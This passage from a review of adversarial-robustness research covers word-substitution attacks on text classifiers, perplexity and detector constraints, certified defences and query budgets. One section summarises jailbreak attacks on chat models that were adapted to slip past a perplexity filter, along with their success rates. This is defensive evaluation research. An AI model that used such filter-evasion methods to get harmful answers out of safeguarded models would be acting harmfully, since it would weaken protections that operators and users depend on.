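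LanguageTool also misses many errors of the kind that remain. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News texts in which it had found no mistakes and deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. TFAdjusted's strict thresholds favour changes of word form, so its swaps are concentrated where the checker is weakest. MR is also harder for the tool to check because the dataset is all in lower case and already split into separate words and punctuation marks.

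The reported grammatical error rate for TFAdjusted is necessarily 0% on every dataset, because LanguageTool both filtered the texts and scored them. An independent checker or a human reader might find many errors. Chiang and Lee advise researchers to test a checker on the strange sentences that attacks produce before relying on it.

### Can readers tell?

Morris and colleagues tested whether altered text looked suspicious by showing crowd workers a shuffled mix of real and altered MR reviews and asking whether each was "real or computer-altered". The workers' accuracy was 69.2% on TextFooler's examples and 58.8% on TFAdjusted's, compared with 50% for guessing.

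The 69.2% breaks down as follows:

| | Judged real | Judged altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original texts | 814 | 186 |
| TextFooler's texts | 430 | 570 |

The workers accepted 43% of the altered texts as real and wrongly suspected almost 19% of the originals. Because ordinary writing also raises some suspicion, a reasonable target for an attack is to raise no more suspicion than the originals do.

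*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) studied several word-based attacks. Its participants judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, against 21.43% of the originals. On an even mix of the two, those rates would give an accuracy of about 69%, close to the figure for TextFooler. Participants suspected between 46.55% and 68.5% of the altered texts, depending on the attack, and identified 45.28% of the changed words.

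Some of TFAdjusted's improvement may come from changing fewer words. In a comparison on MR, it changed 11.1% of the words in a text, while TextFooler changed 18.9%. In a 20-word review, that is about two words instead of four, which gives readers fewer chances to notice something odd.

Swapping single words may also be a poor way to write natural text, whether a person or an algorithm does it. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 crowd workers attack a RoBERTa classifier by hand. The workers could replace words in IMDB reviews but not add or delete any, and they saw the model's confidence after each attempt. They fooled it 86% of the time when they could use any words, but only 49% of the time when they had to preserve meaning and grammar.

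Other people then rated how natural the results were. In most comparisons, ratings for the human attacks and four automated ones did not differ statistically significantly, although the human versions had fewer grammatical errors than most of the automated ones. The human attackers also needed far fewer queries to the model, averaging 10.9 per successful attack.

### A trained detector as a constraint

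In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on original texts and the outputs of four attacks to estimate the probability that a text was adversarial, which they call the "degree of anomaly". Under their constraint, an attack must keep this probability below 0.5 and also meet its usual limits. The exact cut-off probably matters little, because nearly all texts scored below 0.1 or above 0.9.

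The detector catches some changes that the other checks miss. In one review, an attack changed "couldn't have done any better" to "couldn't have done any best". The edit altered under 5% of the words, left the sentence similarity at 85.2% and added no grammatical errors by the automatic count, but the detector gave it a degree of anomaly of 97.6%.

Adding the constraint sharply reduced the success of attacks on BERT. DeepWordBug is an attack that introduces typing errors.

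| Attack | MR, without | MR, with | IMDB, without | IMDB, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWordBug | 82.3% | 8.9% | 74.5% | 28.6% |
| TextFooler | 80.4% | 39.8% | 86.6% | 41.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 84.7% | 15.4% | 87.4% | 18.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models like BERT are more robust than earlier attacks suggested. But the detector is itself a neural network, so an attack can fool it too. TextFooler's results on MR are consistent with this. The detector caught 81.8% of TextFooler's ordinary outputs, so discarding those would have left a success rate of about 15%. When TextFooler could search for texts that passed the detector, its success rate was 39.8%. Some of the extra examples may be natural, but others may be unnatural texts that the detector missed.

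BERT-Attack did not recover in the same way. On MR, it achieved 15.4% under the constraint, less than the 21% or so that would have remained after discarding its detected outputs. Perhaps the detector also blocked intermediate texts that a word-by-word search must pass through to reach a successful one.

The training labels are also a problem, because they record whether a text came from an attack, not whether people found it odd. The detector may therefore have learned patterns specific to the attacks in its training data, which included TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug. It also detected three attacks it had not seen, which suggests that it learned something more general, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training on a few specific attacks may limit it. Their evidence that the undetected texts are more natural is a plot of the detector's internal representations, which cannot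 show whether human readers would agree.

The detector's published precision and recall in the TextFooler tests imply that it also wrongly flagged about 4% of unaltered texts on MR and 13% on the entailment dataset MNLI. If it rejects natural rewordings too, it will inflate measured robustness, as an overly strict similarity threshold does.

### Perplexity limits for chat models

The same questions arise when researchers test whether altered prompts can make a safety-trained chat model answer harmful requests. Some of the most successful attacks add text that looks like gibberish, so limiting perplexity seems a natural constraint.

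In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) calculated perplexity from how often pairs of neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words) occur in a collection of one trillion tokens, instead of using a neural network. Anyone can therefore look up which pair made a prompt score badly. They applied the perplexity limit to stretches of eight tokens and set it so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

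The limit blocked nearly all the successes of the two strongest attacks in their original form. The team then adapted both attacks to stay within it. Across ten open models, the strongest attack's average success rate fell from 89% without the limit to 82% with it, and the other's fell from 28% to 24%. Both did better than three attacks designed to write more fluent text, which averaged between 10% and 19% under the same limit. Testing only the original attacks would have made the limit look far more protective than it was.

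A tighter limit, set to accept 95% of ordinary text, had a larger effect. The strongest attack then struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on one model, Llama 2 7B. But a real service with that limit would reject about one in twenty ordinary inputs.

Boreiko and colleagues also measured perplexity with the chat model itself. On a sample of 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, the adapted attack succeeded 62% of the time under either measure, but it needed about four and a half times as much computation when the chat model did the scoring. An evaluation that allowed less computation could therefore have made the model look more robust than it was.

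Perplexity also depends on the text used to train the language model. The word-pair counts came from a mainly English collection, and the perplexity limit rejected 0.3% of the test requests in English, 29.0% of the same requests translated into German, and 68.7% of those translated into Finnish.

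## Substitution sets: which replacement words are allowed

The substitution set is the list of replacement words an attack may try for a given word. Similarity and grammar checks can only remove words from this list. A model can look robust because the list has no words that would fool it, or fragile because the list includes many words that readers wouldn't accept as replacements.

### Where the candidates come from

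Most attacks get their candidate words from a dictionary, word embeddings or a language model. PWWS looks up synonyms in WordNet, TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings, and BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT's predictions. An attack that uses BERT can either hide the original word, so that BERT predicts a replacement from the rest of the sentence, or leave the word visible.

Chiang and Lee printed the embedding and BERT lists for words in one news headline, "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". The table gives some candidates for "team", along with WordNet's entry.

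| Source | Candidates for "team" |
| --- | --- |
| WordNet | squad, team up |
| Counter-fitted neighbours | group, squad, teams, panel, task, machine, computer, equipment, appliance, chore, remit |
| BERT, word hidden | group, company, sponsor, investor, rocket, helicopter, google, planet, charity |
| BERT, word visible | crew, group, firm, club, partnership, country, weekend, button, boat |

When "Team" is hidden, BERT has only the rest of the headline to go on, and investors and rockets can set a private launch date as well as teams can. The words for machines among the counter-fitted neighbours are more surprising, but they may come from translation. Counter-fitting learns many of its synonyms from paraphrases that share a foreign translation, and the Spanish "equipo" can mean either a team or equipment. When TextFooler attacked this headline, it replaced "Team" with "Remit".

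Character edits, such as DeepWordBug's, need no list of synonyms. Inserting, deleting or replacing one letter of "team" gives 230 different strings. Some, such as "steam", "beam" and "tea", are real words, but most are not, and a reader can usually tell what the writer meant. The main requirement is therefore legibility for a character edit and preserved meaning for a word swap. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) points out that a spell checker can easily correct typos. It would not flag a substitute such as "remit", which is a correctly spelled word.

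### How many candidates are synonyms?

WordNet groups synonyms by sense, but PWWS pools the groups for all of a word's senses. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier trained on AG News, which replaced 26,600 words in total. Only 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% were synonyms in some other sense. (An appendix table in the same paper gives 16% and 73%.) In one news item, a scientist had analysed a politician's blood, which the attack changed to "his lineage". In another, the attack changed "Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "profits yield to bailiwick Peptides".

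The other methods do worse. Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had changed in AG News, generated a list of 30 candidate replacements for each, and sorted the candidates by type. The table shows the average number of each type per list.

| Method | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Anything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
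| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

A list of 30 therefore contains at best about one synonym, usually in the wrong sense. Because the lists average 0.22 right-sense synonyms, at most 22% of the words had one or more on their list.

TextFooler's filters did little to fix this. Of the roughly 49,500 words it swapped in during successful attacks on the same classifier, 91% were in the "anything else" group and only 4% were synonyms in any sense.

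The dictionary test is strict, though. WordNet does not list "crew" as a synonym of "team", so the swap counts as "anything else", even though "Second Private Crew Sets Launch Date" would be a good headline. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the swaps in this group. When Hauser and colleagues showed people TextFooler's swaps in context, about a quarter scored above "somewhat agree" for preserving the meaning. So the share of acceptable swaps is probably well above 4%, but still a minority.

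### Rare replacement words

Hauser and colleagues also counted how often the original words and their replacements appeared in BERT's fine-tuning data. The table gives the medians.

| Attack | AG News, original | AG News, replacement | Yelp, original | Yelp, replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
| BAE | 617 | 4 | 4,601 | 44 |
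| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |

Most of these replacement words will have appeared in BERT's pretraining data. But the fine-tuning data has hundreds of examples linking the original word to a topic, and very few for the replacement. Many of the errors may therefore come from gaps in the fine-tuning data rather than a general inability to handle synonyms.

The replacement words are also less typical of the correct topic than the words they replace. In AG News, 67% of the words TextFooler removed were most typical of the correct topic, compared with 25% of the words it inserted, which is about what chance would give with four topics. For BAE, only 9% of the inserted words were most typical of the correct topic, so most were more typical of a wrong one. Hauser and colleagues note that it would be unsurprising if such swaps fooled a classifier that only counted words.

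If gaps in the training data cause the errors, filling them should help. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of the texts, with important words replaced by random neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on AG News and from 90% to 30% on Yelp, while clean accuracy barely changed. Unfamiliar words therefore seem to explain much of the problem, but the attack still worked more than half the time on AG News.

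BERT-Attack succeeded on 79% of AG News texts with fairly common replacements, so rare words aren't necessary. Its weak similarity checks may explain this, because they allow ordinary words that change the meaning. It is also unclear how far the other attacks select for rare words, because the counts compare the inserted words with the words they replaced, not with the other candidates on the list. A common word's neighbours are mostly rarer than it is, so even a random choice from the list would probably produce some of the gap in frequency.

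### The size of the set

The number of candidates per word, usually called $K$, varies widely. The genetic attack from 2018 uses 8, BERT-Attack uses 48 and TextFooler uses 50.

Li and colleagues ran five attacks on BERT with different values of $K$, holding the other limits fixed. On AG News, accuracy under attack fell as $K$ rose, but by less with each increase. Accuracy fell very little beyond about 50, so they used 50 as the maximum in their benchmark. They chose 50 for IMDB by the same procedure.

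The flattening has a few likely causes, which the experiment didn't separate. A fifty-first candidate matters only if it does more damage than all of the first fifty. For embedding neighbours, it is also further from the original word than any of them, so the similarity checks are more likely to reject it. The attacks also use greedy search, which chooses a replacement for one word before moving to the next. If an attacker can change ten words, going from 8 candidates per word to 50 raises the number of possible texts from $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, to $51^{10}$, about $10^{17}$. A greedy attack tries only a few hundred of them. The flat curve therefore shows that greedy attacks gain little from longer lists, but a more thorough search might gain more.

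Li and colleagues warn that a larger $K$ produces worse adversarial examples, because nothing guarantees that all the candidates are synonyms. The plateau at 50 therefore doesn't mean that words have 50 usable substitutes. A shorter list would remove many bad substitutes but also lower the attack's success rate, so attack designers have little reason to use one.

### When the defence knows the attacker's list

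Many defences use a synonym list too. SAFER uses its list to make many random rewordings of a text, classifies each one, and combines the results. DNE and ASCC train the model on points in the region of embedding space between a word and its listed synonyms. In earlier studies, the defence often used the same list as the attack.

Li and colleagues tested all three defences with and without the attacker's list. The table gives accuracy under attack on AG News. TextBugger is another word-substitution attack in their benchmark.

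| Defence | TextFooler, shared list | TextFooler, separate lists | TextBugger, shared list | TextBugger, separate lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 42.2% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 44.2% | 37.0% |

An undefended BERT scored 19.1% under TextFooler, so SAFER raised the score by 27.5 points with the shared list and by 12.7 without it. More than half of its apparent benefit therefore came from sharing the attacker's list. Sharing can also change which defence looks best. RanMASK, which hides random words and needs no synonym list, scored 37.9% under TextFooler, which is lower than all three defences when they share the attacker's list but higher than all three when they don't.

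The two separate lists overlapped. The attackers used counter-fitted embeddings and the defenders used ordinary GloVe embeddings, but for words with an entry in both lists, the attackers' list included 73% of the defenders' synonyms. Less similar lists might have lowered the scores further. However, ordinary embeddings often place antonyms close together, so the defenders' list was probably also lower in quality, which may explain some of the drop.

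Li and colleagues recommend that future studies assume the defender cannot see the attacker's list. I think reporting results both with and without access to the list is more informative, since the difference shows how much the defence depends on anticipating the attacker's replacement words.

### What a synonym certificate covers

A certificate like that of Jia and colleagues makes the same dependence explicit, because it covers only the words on a chosen list. If the set for "team" contains only "team" and "squad", the proof covers "Second Private Squad" in combination with every allowed change elsewhere in the headline, but it doesn't cover "Second Private Crew". The embedding of "crew" may lie outside the box used in the proof, where the model's behavior is not guaranteed.

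The proof fails if every word is allowed as a replacement. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains that the box at each position would then have to contain the whole vocabulary. Together, the boxes would contain every text of that length, including both glowing and terrible reviews. The proof would have to show that the classifier gives all of these texts the same label, which a useful classifier can't do.

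A robustness guarantee has to cover a defined set of substitutions. A program can't check "every rewording that keeps the meaning" because nobody can write out that set. Real attackers don't have to follow a defender's list, but a stated list lets readers see what the certificate leaves out, and the defender can extend the list and run the proof again.

Such proofs are hard to apply to large networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the box method gave no usable result for BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the network's depth. Its method, which adds random noise instead, certified 76.45% accuracy on IMDB under word substitutions. Work on substitution-only certificates continues in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026). *CluCERT* (2025) extends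 the approach to large language models, using a substitution list that combines WordNet, embedding neighbours and specialist vocabularies.

### Certificates for insertions and deletions

RanMASK's certificate avoids the synonym list by allowing any replacement word but limiting how many words may change. But Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word takes a text outside any substitution certificate. Their method instead certifies edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

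CERT-ED builds on *RS-Del* (2023), which introduced the idea of deleting parts of the input at random. For text, the defence deletes each word with probability $p$, often 0.9, and classifies what is left. It repeats this thousands of times and chooses the most common label. If an attacker has replaced $r$ words, there is a probability of $p^r$ that the deletion removes all of them, leaving something the original text could equally have produced. The attack can therefore change any label's share of the votes by at most $1-p^r$. If the leading label has a share $\mu_1$ and the runner-up $\mu_2$, the prediction is safe as long as

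$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 > 2\,(1 - p^r)$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when the $r$ edits include insertions and deletions. The method estimates the shares by sampling, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

With $p = 0.9$, surviving six edits requires a lead of about 94 percentage points. Seven would require more than 100, which is impossible. A higher deletion rate raises the maximum number of edits but leaves the classifier with less text to work with. The table shows the results with a RoBERTa classifier, using the best deletion rate that the team tried for each dataset.

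| Dataset | Average length in words | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, CERT-ED | Median certified edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin (emails) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The guarantees hold, but only for a few edits. On AG News, CERT-ED can typically certify two edits, while TextFooler makes about nine on average. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, which can usually still be classified with more words missing. Across four datasets, this raised the mean number of certified edits by an average of over 50%, with little loss of clean accuracy.

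Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead certify character edits without random sampling. They calculate $G$, the most that one edit can change the gap between two labels' scores. If the correct label leads by $g$, the prediction is safe for up to $\lfloor g/G \rfloor$ edits, and checking this takes a single run of the model. On AG News, their small convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 38.8% against one character edit and 13.9% against two. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this family of methods, describes the work as a first step for text.

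Zhang and colleagues offer certificates for substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion, and report an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. But their guarantee for insertions limits how far the embeddings may move, not how many words an attacker may add. According to the CERT-ED paper, these guarantees cover zero edits for any text longer than two words when converted into edit distance.

Edit distance has the opposite weakness to a synonym list, because it includes changes that should alter the answer. Adding "not" to "I would recommend this film" is a single edit that reverses the review. A model certified against that edit must give both versions the same label, so it gets one wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that CERT-ED may have lost the most clean accuracy on IMDB because a single word can reverse a review.

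## Limits on changed words and on queries

Similarity, grammar and word-list constraints control what each change may look like. Most evaluations also limit how many words an attack may change and how often it may query the model. Loosening either limit makes the attack stronger, but the results become less realistic or take more computation to obtain.

### The perturbation rate

For an attack that only substitutes words in a text of $L$ words, the perturbation rate is

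$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of changed words}}{L}$$

Li and colleagues note that most attacks set no limit on the share of words they change, and sometimes change every word in a sentence. In their benchmark of defences, they allow an attack to change 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB. The texts average 44 and 208 words respectively, so the limits are about 13 and 20 words.

The rate counts changed words without measuring how much each change distorts the meaning, so replacing "film" with "films" counts the same as replacing "ride" with "motorbike".

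Average perturbation rates are also hard to compare because papers usually calculate them only over successful attacks. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave TextFooler 50, 100 and then 150 queries per MR review, and its average perturbation rate rose from 11.4% to 14.9%, probably because the extra queries let it succeed on harder reviews that needed more swaps. An attack that only works on easy texts can therefore seem more subtle than it is. For this reason, Guo and colleagues left attacks with much lower success rates out of their comparisons of text quality.

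### Calculating a query budget

TextFooler's greedy search replaces each word at most once. With $K$ candidates per word, it needs up to $K \times L$ queries to try them all, and Li and colleagues use this product as their query budget:

$$50 \times 44 = 2{,}200 \text{ on AG News}, \qquad 50 \times 208 = 10{,}400 \text{ on IMDB}$$

The deletion test that ranks the words adds only one query per word.

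Other search methods scale differently. The table follows Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*.

| Search method | What it does | Queries grow with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy with word ranking | Ranks the words once, then replaces them in that order | $K L$ |
| Full greedy | Tries every word at every step and keeps the best swap | $K L^2$ |
| Beam search | Does the same for the $b$ best texts found so far | $b K L^2$ |
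| Genetic algorithm | Changes and recombines $p$ texts over $g$ rounds | $g p K$ |
| Particle swarm | Moves $p$ texts towards the best ones found, over $g$ rounds | $g p K L$ |

Full greedy search tries every candidate for every word before making its first swap. If all the candidates passed the constraints, that first swap would use up the 2,200 queries allowed on AG News. TextFooler needed only 317 queries per text against an undefended BERT, about a seventh of the limit. The limit therefore barely affects TextFooler but severely restricts more thorough searches. Li and colleagues found in preliminary tests that genetic and particle-swarm attacks performed poorly under this limit.

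### Better search or looser constraints?

TextFooler's reported advantage over the earlier genetic attack came from its looser constraints, not from its search method. Morris and colleagues showed this by comparing the two searches against BERT on MR under the same constraints, once with TextFooler's loose set and once with TFAdjusted's strict set.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
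| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| Loose | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Strict | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

Genetic search had a higher success rate than greedy search under both sets of constraints, but the difference was less than four percentage points. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by more than 80 points. Genetic search also used 42 times as many queries as greedy search under the loose constraints and 164 times as many under the strict ones.

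Greedy search needed so few queries because the strict constraints reject most candidates before the attack queries the model. An MR review has about 20 words, so the deletion test alone probably accounts for most of the 27 queries.

Yoo and colleagues compared more search methods, with no limit on queries. The table shows their results for BERT on Yelp with two sources of candidate words. One is the counter-fitted embeddings, with a word-similarity threshold of 0.9. The other is HowNet, a database that breaks words down into units of meaning, with no such threshold.

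| Search method | Embeddings: success | Embeddings: queries | HowNet: success | HowNet: queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy with deletion ranking | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Full greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam search (8 texts) | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

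Again, the allowed words mattered more than the search method. The genetic algorithm beat TextFooler, but in the table's 15 comparisons with beam search, it had a higher success rate in only one and used more queries in 11.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Yoo and colleagues also plotted attack success against the query budget, up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and 3,000 on shorter texts. On Yelp and MR, greedy search with word ranking did best at small budgets, but full greedy and beam search overtook it at larger ones. At the very smallest budgets, replacing words in random order worked better than ranking them by deletion, because ranking uses queries before the first swap. On the short texts of the entailment dataset SNLI, ranking often used more queries than it saved. With the embedding candidates, full greedy search averaged seven queries per success, against 22 for deletion ranking.

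The order of two standard attacks can also reverse within a narrow range of budgets. Guo and colleagues measured these success rates against BERT on MR:

| Queries allowed | TextBugger | TextFooler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 58.9% | 51.9% |
| 150 | 63.3% | 73.2% |

TextBugger would rank as the stronger attack in a study with a budget of 100 queries, but as the weaker one with a budget of 150. The same reversal occurred on Yelp between 400 and 600 queries. On AG News and IMDB, TextBugger stayed slightly ahead at every budget tested.

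A query cap can reverse the ranking of attacks by a much larger margin. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) compared a new attack with PWWS, using the same candidates and constraints for both. Without a query cap, PWWS succeeded slightly more often against BERT on IMDB (97.5% against 96.4%), but it needed an average of 1,584 queries, while the new attack needed 563. With a cap of 1,000 queries, the new attack fooled BERT on at least 200 more of the 500 test reviews than any competing attack.

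A fixed query budget can restrict an attack more on long texts than on short ones. Yu and colleagues gave every attack 2,000 queries per text. On the short texts of MR, a particle-swarm attack that used confidence scores slightly outperformed their label-only TextHacker, 74.4% to 73.1%. On the longer texts of IMDB, it did much worse than TextHacker, 60.3% to 81.5%.

### Label-only attacks and the number of changed words

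Label-only attacks can achieve high success rates with few queries. In Guo and colleagues' tests on MR, label-only attacks fooled BERT on 90.7% of reviews with 50 queries, compared with 13.7% for TextFooler, which also uses the confidence scores. Label-only attacks often need few queries to find a heavily altered text that changes the label, and they use the rest to make the text more like the original.

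With more queries, TextFooler succeeded more often, while the main effect on the label-only attacks was that they needed to change fewer words. When the budget increased from 50 to 150 queries, the success rate of LeapAttack, a label-only attack, rose only from 90.7% to 94.6%, but the share of words it changed fell from 23.6% to 14.7%. Guo and colleagues' own attack, LBA, tracks which word positions have helped to change the label and uses this record to sample new combinations of swaps. It had the same success rates as LeapAttack because it starts in the same way, but it changed only 14.0% of the words with 50 queries.

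Some of these early successes probably changed the correct label. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify LBA's 50-query examples from MR, it gave 66.2% of them the original label, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered reviews.

A limit on changed words can matter more than the query budget. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested LeapAttack against BERT on MR reviews with 100 queries. The attack succeeded on 37.6% of reviews and changed 5.0% of the words on average. In Guo and colleagues' tests with the same number of queries, it succeeded on 93.6% and changed 17.0%. The BERT models may have differed, but a tighter limit on changed words in *PivotAttack* probably explains most of the gap.

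Liang and colleagues' attack did better, at 47.5%. It looks for a small group of words that keeps the label stable while other words are randomly masked, then replaces the words in that group. They also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on Yelp. The attack succeeded on 16.1% of reviews before the model was fine-tuned on the task and 3.9% afterward.

### Getting more from each query

Attackers can also save queries by learning from texts they have already attacked. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, trained a simple classifier on earlier queries to predict which words were worth replacing. They also used the most damaging swap found so far to choose which synonyms to try next. On IMDB, this cut TextFooler's average number of queries from 1,134 to 404, while BERT's accuracy under attack barely changed, from 13.6% to 13.4%.

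*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead recorded how much each replacement had lowered the model's confidence in earlier texts, and skipped those that had had little effect. On IMDB, the attack used 502 queries, compared with 694 for TextFooler, and left BERT with an accuracy of 11.7%, compared with 11.2%. Its advantage shrank as the query budget grew, while PivotAttack's lead over its competitors widened. The gap between attacks at one budget is therefore a poor guide to the gap at another.

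An attacker can do some of the work without querying the target. Maheshwary and colleagues ranked words partly with a separate network they trained on other data. They also grouped similar rewordings and queried the target with only one from each group.

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that, without constraints, simple rules based on nearest neighbours could succeed on nearly every text with about a tenth of the usual queries. However, when Lv and colleagues tested an attack from that study on IMDB, BERT's accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 11.7% under their own attack. The earlier attack used only 125 queries per review, a quarter as many as theirs.

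Other studies have made the search more efficient. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that keeps updating its estimate of which positions matter, and reports more successes with fewer queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) reports cutting queries on IMDB from 425 to 362 while keeping the success rate at 98%.

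A fixed cap on queries does not represent a fixed level of threat, because a model that withstands 400 queries from one attack may fail against another that uses them more efficiently. A per-text cap also does not account for what the attacker learned from earlier texts or from its own models.

### Should an evaluation cap queries?

Li and colleagues argue for capping queries because real attackers can't make unlimited queries, large searches make benchmarks slow, and almost no model can stay accurate under massive querying, which they consider unfair to defenders. Heavy querying can also alert the service under attack. Li and Yang estimated in 2022 that 1,000 queries to a commercial text classifier would cost between $0.50 and $1.

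From a security point of view, however, a query cap reflects how many queries an attacker is willing to make. At Li and Yang's prices, 2,200 queries would cost about $1 to $2, which is trivial for a spammer who can reuse one successful message many times. An attacker with a copy of the model pays no fee per query and doesn't risk detection while querying it.

The fairness argument for a query cap is also weaker when the constraints are strict. Morris and colleagues' genetic search made over 4,000 queries per review and still succeeded only 12.0% of the time. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on MR with embedding candidates, beam search, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm all reached 21.8%, with 175, 516 and 2,413 queries respectively. Because such different searches got the same result, they probably found most of the adversarial examples that the constraints allow. A query cap seems more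 necessary on long texts or with loose constraints, where a larger search keeps finding more adversarial examples.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A test that limits changed words or queries can measure how hard it is for a particular attack to fool the model, which is useful for a service that limits queries, but it doesn't prove that the texts the attack failed on have no adversarial examples. For instance, a defence that randomises the model's outputs may only slow the search for them.

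Plotting success against the budget addresses both questions better than a single figure. Let $q_i$ be the number of queries the attack needs to fool the model on text $i$, with $q_i = \infty$ if it never does. For $N$ attempted texts, the success rate at budget $B$ is

$$S(B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[q_i \le B]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the curve is still rising at the cap, a larger budget would probably lower the model's measured robustness. If it has levelled off, the search has probably found nearly all it can. TextFooler's curve must eventually level off because the attack runs out of words to replace, so evaluators also need to try a more thorough method such as beam search.

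For most attacks, one long run gives the results for every smaller query budget, since the evaluator only has to record how many queries the attack had used when each text first fooled the model. PivotAttack needs a separate run for each budget, because it sets in advance how many queries to spend on finding important words and allows more changes when it has more queries left.

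## What human judges say about validity

Similarity scores, grammar checkers and word lists are proxies for human judgements, which several studies have collected directly. The share of successful TextFooler examples that count as valid ranges from about 4% in one study to 93% in another. Much of this gap arises because the judges had to decide different things.

### Meaning, label and naturalness

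Judges can check whether an altered text means the same as the original, whether it should keep the same label, and whether it reads as though a person wrote it. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers about each separately: whether the altered text was a good paraphrase of the original, whether its sentiment was positive or negative, and how natural it sounded. Workers saw the original only for the paraphrase question.

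A text can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, replacing "wherefore" with "why" preserves the text's meaning and keeps it natural, but can change the correct label if the task is to date the text.

An attack can reverse the meaning of a word without reversing the sentiment that people see in the text. In an example from Mozes and colleagues, a reviewer called a film one of the "dullest" they had ever seen, and TextFooler changed the word to "neatest". People who read the altered review gave its sentiment an average of 1.0 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), even lower than the original's 1.9, presumably because the rest of the review was clearly negative. They also found it fairly natural, rating it 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the original.

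For a sentiment classifier, the label check determines whether the model made a mistake. Meaning and naturalness matter more if the attacker also needs to convince a reader. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* gives the example of fake news, which has to get past a detector and still mislead people.

### Rating one substitution at a time

Hauser and colleagues had crowd workers judge individual word substitutions made by four attacks on BERT. For 100 substitutions per attack, the workers saw 11-word fragments of the original and altered text, one above the other, with the changed word highlighted. They rated the statement "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For another 100 per attack, they saw only the original word and its replacement.

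| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated at least "somewhat agree" in context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Every average rating is below 4, the neutral point. PWWS was rated much lower in context, which is consistent with how it often chooses synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. The two attacks that use BERT's predictions were rated slightly higher in context, but a word that fits a sentence can still change its meaning.

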